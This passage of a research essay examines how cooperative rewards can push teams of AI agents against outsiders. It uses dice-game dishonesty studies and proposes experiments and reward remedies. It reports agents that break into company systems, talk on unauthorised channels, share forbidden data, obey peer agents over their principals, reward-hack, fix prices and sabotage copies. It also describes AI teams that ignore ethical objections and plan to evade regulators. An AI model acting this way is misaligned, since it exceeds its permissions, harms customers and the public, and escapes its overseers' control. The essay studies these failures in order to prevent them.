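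The moves should be real actions in a task such as joint programming, where an agent can fix a colleague's bug or introduce one, so that the model can't succeed just by learning which label to pick. The prompts should be identical in all three conditions, because permission to cheat changed what Jose and Stastny's models carried over even when the reward stayed the same. A fourth copy should train alone on the same programming problems for just as long, to show what further training does without a partner.

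The researchers would then freeze the parameters and test all four copies, along with the original model, on tasks that look nothing like programming. They could start with the simulated situations from the Concordia contest, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. These include haggling, workers deciding whether to act together against an employer, and friends choosing a pub. Agents face unfamiliar situations and partners, sometimes as one newcomer in an established group and sometimes as the majority. The contest's own results are not evidence about goal structures, because entrants wrote the program around a language model and could not train the model.

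Concordia rewards agents for finding gains that both sides share, so it would not be a sufficient test on its own. The tests should also include favours that nobody can return, chances to mislead a customer, and requests from a former teammate to hide a mistake. These cases would help distinguish dispositions that produce the same behaviour in training.

Researchers need several training runs for each reward, because runs with the same settings can end very differently. Piche and colleagues trained eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split, and the runs' average scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. If two conditions with eight runs each varied this much, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 8.5 × √(2/8), or 4.3 points. Researchers could then detect only differences of roughly 9 points or more, a large part of the 22.5-point gap between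 fully greedy and fully cooperative play. Testing each trained model on thousands more tasks would not solve this, because the variation is between runs.

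## When cooperating agents act against outsiders

A cooperative reward usually leaves out customers, other companies and the public, so they get zero weight however large w, the weight on teammates' rewards, is. Suppose an act takes 1 point from an agent, gives each of its four teammates 2 points and takes 20 from a customer. The act lowers the agent's reward by 1 point at w = 0 but raises it by 8 − 1 = 7 points at w = 1. Making a team more cooperative can therefore give its members a reason to harm outsiders that they wouldn't have if each worked for itself.

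### Pairs who lie together

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) tested whether people lie more when a partner shares the gain. In each of 20 rounds, one player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then privately rolled and reported a number. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise neither earned anything. Nobody could check the rolls, and the experimenters paid for any false matches.

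If both players reported their die rolls honestly, their reports would match in one round out of six on average. The 20 pairs with this rule reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, and half of the second players claimed a match in every round. First players lied too, since their reports averaged 5.02 and a fair die averages 3.5.

Weisel and Shalvi also varied what the second player earned, and had 36 people play both roles alone.

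| Second player's pay | Rounds with a reported match |
|---|---|
| the matching number | 81.5% |
| €6 for any match | 76.5% |
| €1 for any match | 61% |
| €1 whether or not the numbers match | 41.5% |
| one person plays both roles | 55% |
| expected from honest players | 16.7% |

Second players who were paid a fixed €1 gained nothing from a match, yet they reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have. They seem to have lied as a favour to their partner.

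Pairs may have lied more than individuals simply because their lies earned more in total. A false pair of sixes brought a lone player €6 but brought two partners €12 between them, so anyone who cared at all about their partner had more reason to lie. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2025) tested a similar question in children and removed this difference in reward. Each star that a child reported rolling earned two stickers, whether the child played alone or shared the benefit with a partner. The children still cheated more when they benefited together.

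Later studies of adults found less lying than Weisel and Shalvi did. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that Wouda and colleagues repeated the shared-gain version and found a similar but smaller effect. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), covered 123 experimental conditions, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. In the 32 conditions that used the dice game with shared gains, second players reported a match in 52% of rounds on average, which is about three times the honest rate but close to the rate for Weisel and Shalvi's lone players. The meta-analysis included only groups, so it can't show whether people lie more together than alone.

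Leib and colleagues put all the tasks on one scale, from 0 for honest reports to 100 for the most profitable lie, and the average was 36. Groups scored about 17 points lower when their lies hurt other participants or a charity than when only the experimenters lost money. Most people therefore seem to care somewhat about outsiders, even when harming them doesn't reduce their own payoff. But the difference was clear only in tasks where group members reported at the same time.

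Groups whose members gained equally did not lie significantly more than groups whose members gained unequally. The estimated difference was about 10 points, but the true difference could be zero. Weisel and Shalvi's conclusion that equal shares are especially corrupting is therefore uncertain.

The averages also combine very different tasks. Groups scored 33 in the dice game but 9 in a common puzzle task. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticized an earlier meta-analysis of dishonesty for the same reason, arguing that even studies of private coin flips differ too much to combine. Leib and colleagues adapted their measure from that meta-analysis.

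Partners influenced each other. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68% of second players claimed a match in every round, compared with 26% of those with other first players. Payoffs could explain part of this difference, because matching a six earns the most. The first player's example probably mattered too, because people did not lie more when Weisel and Shalvi doubled all the payoffs in a British replication.

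A trained network would probably lie in this game too, but the difference between pairs and individuals might disappear. Reporting a false match raises the reward for both a lone agent and a pair, so enough training would probably teach both to report a match every time. People who work alone hold back because they want to think of themselves as honest, and having a partner seems to weaken that restraint, but a network has such restraint only if earlier training produced it.

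The fixed-pay condition should produce a larger difference in networks than in people. An agent with a fixed reward learns nothing from its partner's gain at w = 0, so it should keep its initial behavior, whereas at w = 1 it would learn to lie for its partner's benefit.

### OpenAI's explanation

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal security tests broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face, without any person directing them to. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they communicated with each other, and in August the company offered an explanation.

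According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company trains its models to divide tasks among several agents, which exchange information through an approved tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool also found ways to collaborate, and training then reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as generalisation from the approved setting, "where collaborating with other agents is beneficial". This is an example of carry-over, since the agents learned to cooperate where developers wanted it and then did so in settings where developers had ruled it out.

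OpenAI based this on a review of the models' written reasoning during training. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. That fits the explanation, but a stronger test would be to train a copy of the model without any collaborative tasks and check whether the behaviour still appeared.

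Cooperating agents acting against outsiders may become a more common problem. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will use more teams of agents as tasks get longer, because working in parallel saves time. The agents often have to coordinate and share what they have learned, which gives developers a reason to train them together.

### Giving up a score for the group

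The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. This would be surprising if training had rewarded each agent only for its own success.

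The agents may have learned to do this from a summed reward, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it used one. Its statement that collaboration was "beneficial" would also be true if each agent was rewarded only for its own score and scored higher with information from others.

The hypothesis is easiest to follow with five agents. Each has its own task worth 1 point, and all five receive the total. Suppose one agent has a chance p of completing its task, but abandons it to find information that raises each teammate's chance by g. The expected total changes by

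4g − p.

The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile if g is greater than p/4. This is the helping rule at w = 1, with the benefit spread over four teammates.

| Agent's own chance of success | Each teammate's chance must rise by more than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 percentage points |
| 40% | 10 points |
| 20% | 5 points |
| 4% | 1 point |

An agent with a nearly impossible task loses almost nothing by giving up its chance of success, so almost any discovery that helps the others is worth it. The threshold is also lower in larger groups. Among 41 agents it is p/40, so an agent with an 80% chance of success should give it up if doing so raises each of the others' chances by more than 2 percentage points.

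Training might still take a long time to find this strategy. If all five agents start with a 20% chance and one gives up its chance to raise the other four to 28%, the expected total rises from 1 to 1.12. But the total in a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so it would take roughly 450 runs with the sacrifice and 450 without for the gain to reach twice its standard error. A large training programme can include that many if the model tries the sacrifice often enough. Difference rewards would reduce the noise but would still reward the sacrifice.

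The hypothesis also assumes that agents had their own scores to give up during training. An agent that only carries out tasks for a lead agent has no score of its own. Training it on the lead agent's result might instead teach it to follow instructions well.

Some developers use summed rewards. *Avalon-M1* rewarded every member of an organisation for its total earnings, and OpenAI shared rewards among the players of OpenAI Five. Neither example shows how OpenAI trained its 2026 models. The closest experimental support comes from Piche and colleagues, whose agents kept giving coins to greedy partners after training on summed points. But the game was small and involved a single kind of choice, and giving away coins is very different from abandoning an assigned task.

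### Other reasons for a sacrifice

Agents may simply obey one another. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and an agent may treat a message from another agent as an instruction from its user. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four causes of the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that the agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with. The evidence for obedience is therefore more direct than the evidence for the summed reward.

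A model may also help out of agreeableness, even when nobody has given it an order. Training on people's preferences can teach it to please whoever it is talking to, and refusing can seem unfriendly. Models may also imitate human solidarity. Their training data includes many stories about strikers, soldiers and teammates who make sacrifices for a common cause, and a model could continue such a story when a prompt resembles one. The favouritism that Cassel and colleagues found towards a model's own family might add to this when the other agents are copies.

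Ordinary reward hacking doesn't require concern for the group. An agent that can't complete its task honestly may join others because their discoveries could help it cheat. OpenAI lists reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as two more of the causes. This explains why stuck agents cooperated, but not why an agent would risk a score it could still earn. However, an agent that appears to sacrifice its score may believe the score is already lost, in which case it has nothing to give up.

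These explanations lead to different predictions about an agent that has a real chance of completing its own task.

| Explanation | When the agent should give up its score | When it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| summed reward | the group gains more than the agent loses | the group gains less, even if another agent insists |
| obedience | another agent instructs it to | nobody asks, however much the group would gain |
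| agreeableness | anyone makes a friendly request, including an outsider | the agent it is talking to would prefer it to refuse |
| imitation of solidarity | the prompt describes comrades with a common cause | a neutral prompt describes the same payoffs |
| reward hacking | it expects more help with its own task in return | it has nothing to gain for itself |

The summed-reward prediction is the least certain, because an agent may learn a cruder rule than maximizing the total. Tennant and colleagues' model learned to cooperate even when this lowered the total. An agent trained on summed scores might also make sacrifices that lower the group's total, and would then look obedient or agreeable. Varying the request and the size of the benefit would help tell these explanations apart, but the clearest test would be to compare copies of one model, some trained on summed scores and others on separate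 scores.

Several explanations may be true at once. Wijk and colleagues found both a general inclination to help peers and pressure from agents that recruited others. OpenAI also reports that some agents declined to take part because they considered the activity unethical, so agents did not always follow whatever habit the training had produced. On the public evidence, reward hacking and obedience explain much of the behaviour. A summed reward would explain particularly well why agents were willing to risk a score, but that explanation is still a guess.

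### Teams that need no shared reward

Agents can also cooperate against outsiders when each pursues only its own goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents competed as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny.

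Repeated play makes it worthwhile for sellers to keep prices high together at w = 0. A seller that undercuts the others wins more sales today, but the others can cut their prices tomorrow. Customers pay more because the sellers cooperate, and the customers' losses aren't counted in any seller's profit.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon began to sabotage the others' work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Copies therefore don't automatically show solidarity with one another. The result is weaker evidence about copies whose goals are compatible, as they were in OpenAI's tests.

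Anthropic's most relevant study, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compares a team with a single agent on the same job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues set up an AI consultancy and an AI software team, mainly with Claude Opus 4.1, and gave them twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against real companies. In one of the two software tasks, the team had to build a news recommender that attracted many views without spreading misinformation.

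The organisations scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics in all twelve tasks. The difference was especially large when a bank asked for more profitable consumer loans.

| | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Organisation | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The single agent recognised that the most profitable plan would exploit poor borrowers, and proposed a financial health programme instead. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinance automatically, and it planned how to limit attention from regulators.

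Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of labour. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, often did them without considering the project's overall purpose. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethical goal. Some agents in the consultancy raised concerns, but others ignored their emails or excluded them from later discussions.

Part of the gap also reflects the choice of tasks. Shen and colleagues designed them so that the business and ethical goals conflicted, so a team that pursues the business goal more effectively will tend to score lower on ethics. But on the loan task, the single agent refused to pursue the most profitable plan, so a difference in skill doesn't fully explain the gap.

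The result also depended strongly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for agent safety, showed much smaller ethical gaps on the consulting tasks. Models from other companies also showed smaller gaps, but they started from a lower ethical standard. Changing the organisation's structure, for example from hierarchical to flat, made little difference.

These organisations behaved this way without any training on a shared reward. Their parameters stayed fixed, and the agents had only a common goal in the prompt and separate roles. The study therefore can't show what cooperative training does, but it does show that testing each agent alone is not enough. If a developer then rewards such a team for its business result, training will reinforce the plans of the agents that ignored objections. It will also discourage objections, because they lower the team's score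 whenever the other agents listen.

### Whose interests enter the reward

The most direct remedy is to include outsiders in the reward. Call their weight v:

R = own result + w × teammates' results + v × outsiders' results.

In the opening example, the harmful act changes the agent's reward by −1 + 8w − 20v. At w = 1, the act increases the agent's reward if v is below 0.35. A more cooperative team needs a larger weight on outsiders, because its agents gain more reward by harming them.

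The developer also has to notice the harm. If the program or model that scores the agents detects only a quarter of cases, the average penalty falls from 20v to 5v, and v must exceed 1.4. Raising the weight can make up for missed cases on average, but training may then teach agents to prefer the kinds of harm the scoring misses. Some outsiders, such as the customers of a bank that exists only in a training task, can't report what happened to them.

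Paying one member separately is another option. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, giving the second player a fixed wage halved the rate of reported matches and reduced the average cost to the experimenters from €8.56 to €2.80 per round. A developer could reward a reviewing agent for accurate reports, whether or not the team succeeds. The reviewer should have its own parameters, so that training the workers doesn't change it.

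Weisel and Shalvi also tried adding £2 to every payoff, so that even an honest failure earned something. Pairs then lied somewhat less, but the reduction was only marginally significant. The same change would have no effect under group-relative training, because adding a constant to every score raises the group's average by the same amount. A developer would have to reward honest failure specifically, as OpenAI is doing by rewarding agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

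Developers may also be able to make agents cooperate only when their aim is legitimate. Reciprocity alone would not ensure this. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment cooperates with partners that treat it fairly, and sellers who fix prices treat one another fairly when they keep to the agreed price.

One way to teach this would be to train agents on pairs of similar episodes. In both, a teammate asks for a customer's records, and the files, the teammate's politeness and the benefit to the team are the same. The customer has agreed to share the records for this task in the first episode but has refused in the second. The developer would reward the agent for sharing the records in the first, and for refusing and telling a person in the second. The developer would then test the agent on different kinds of permission, and with a teammate that falsely claims to have permission, to find out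 whether it has learned more than to look for the word "agreed".

Research on people suggests that group members' own standards can limit joint dishonesty even when a lie would benefit the whole group. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes an experiment that first measured how closely people followed rules, then had them play the dice game in pairs. Leib and colleagues report that, on their scale of dishonesty, pairs of rule-followers scored 16 and pairs of rule-breakers scored 41, although the payoffs were the same for both. A developer might therefore do better to start cooperative training with a model that already holds such standards, and to check regularly that the shared reward isn't weakening them.

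The best remedy depends on why agents make sacrifices for one another. OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help if they make sacrifices because other agents tell them to. This training would help much less if an agent has learned to work for the group's total reward, because it will make sacrifices without being asked.
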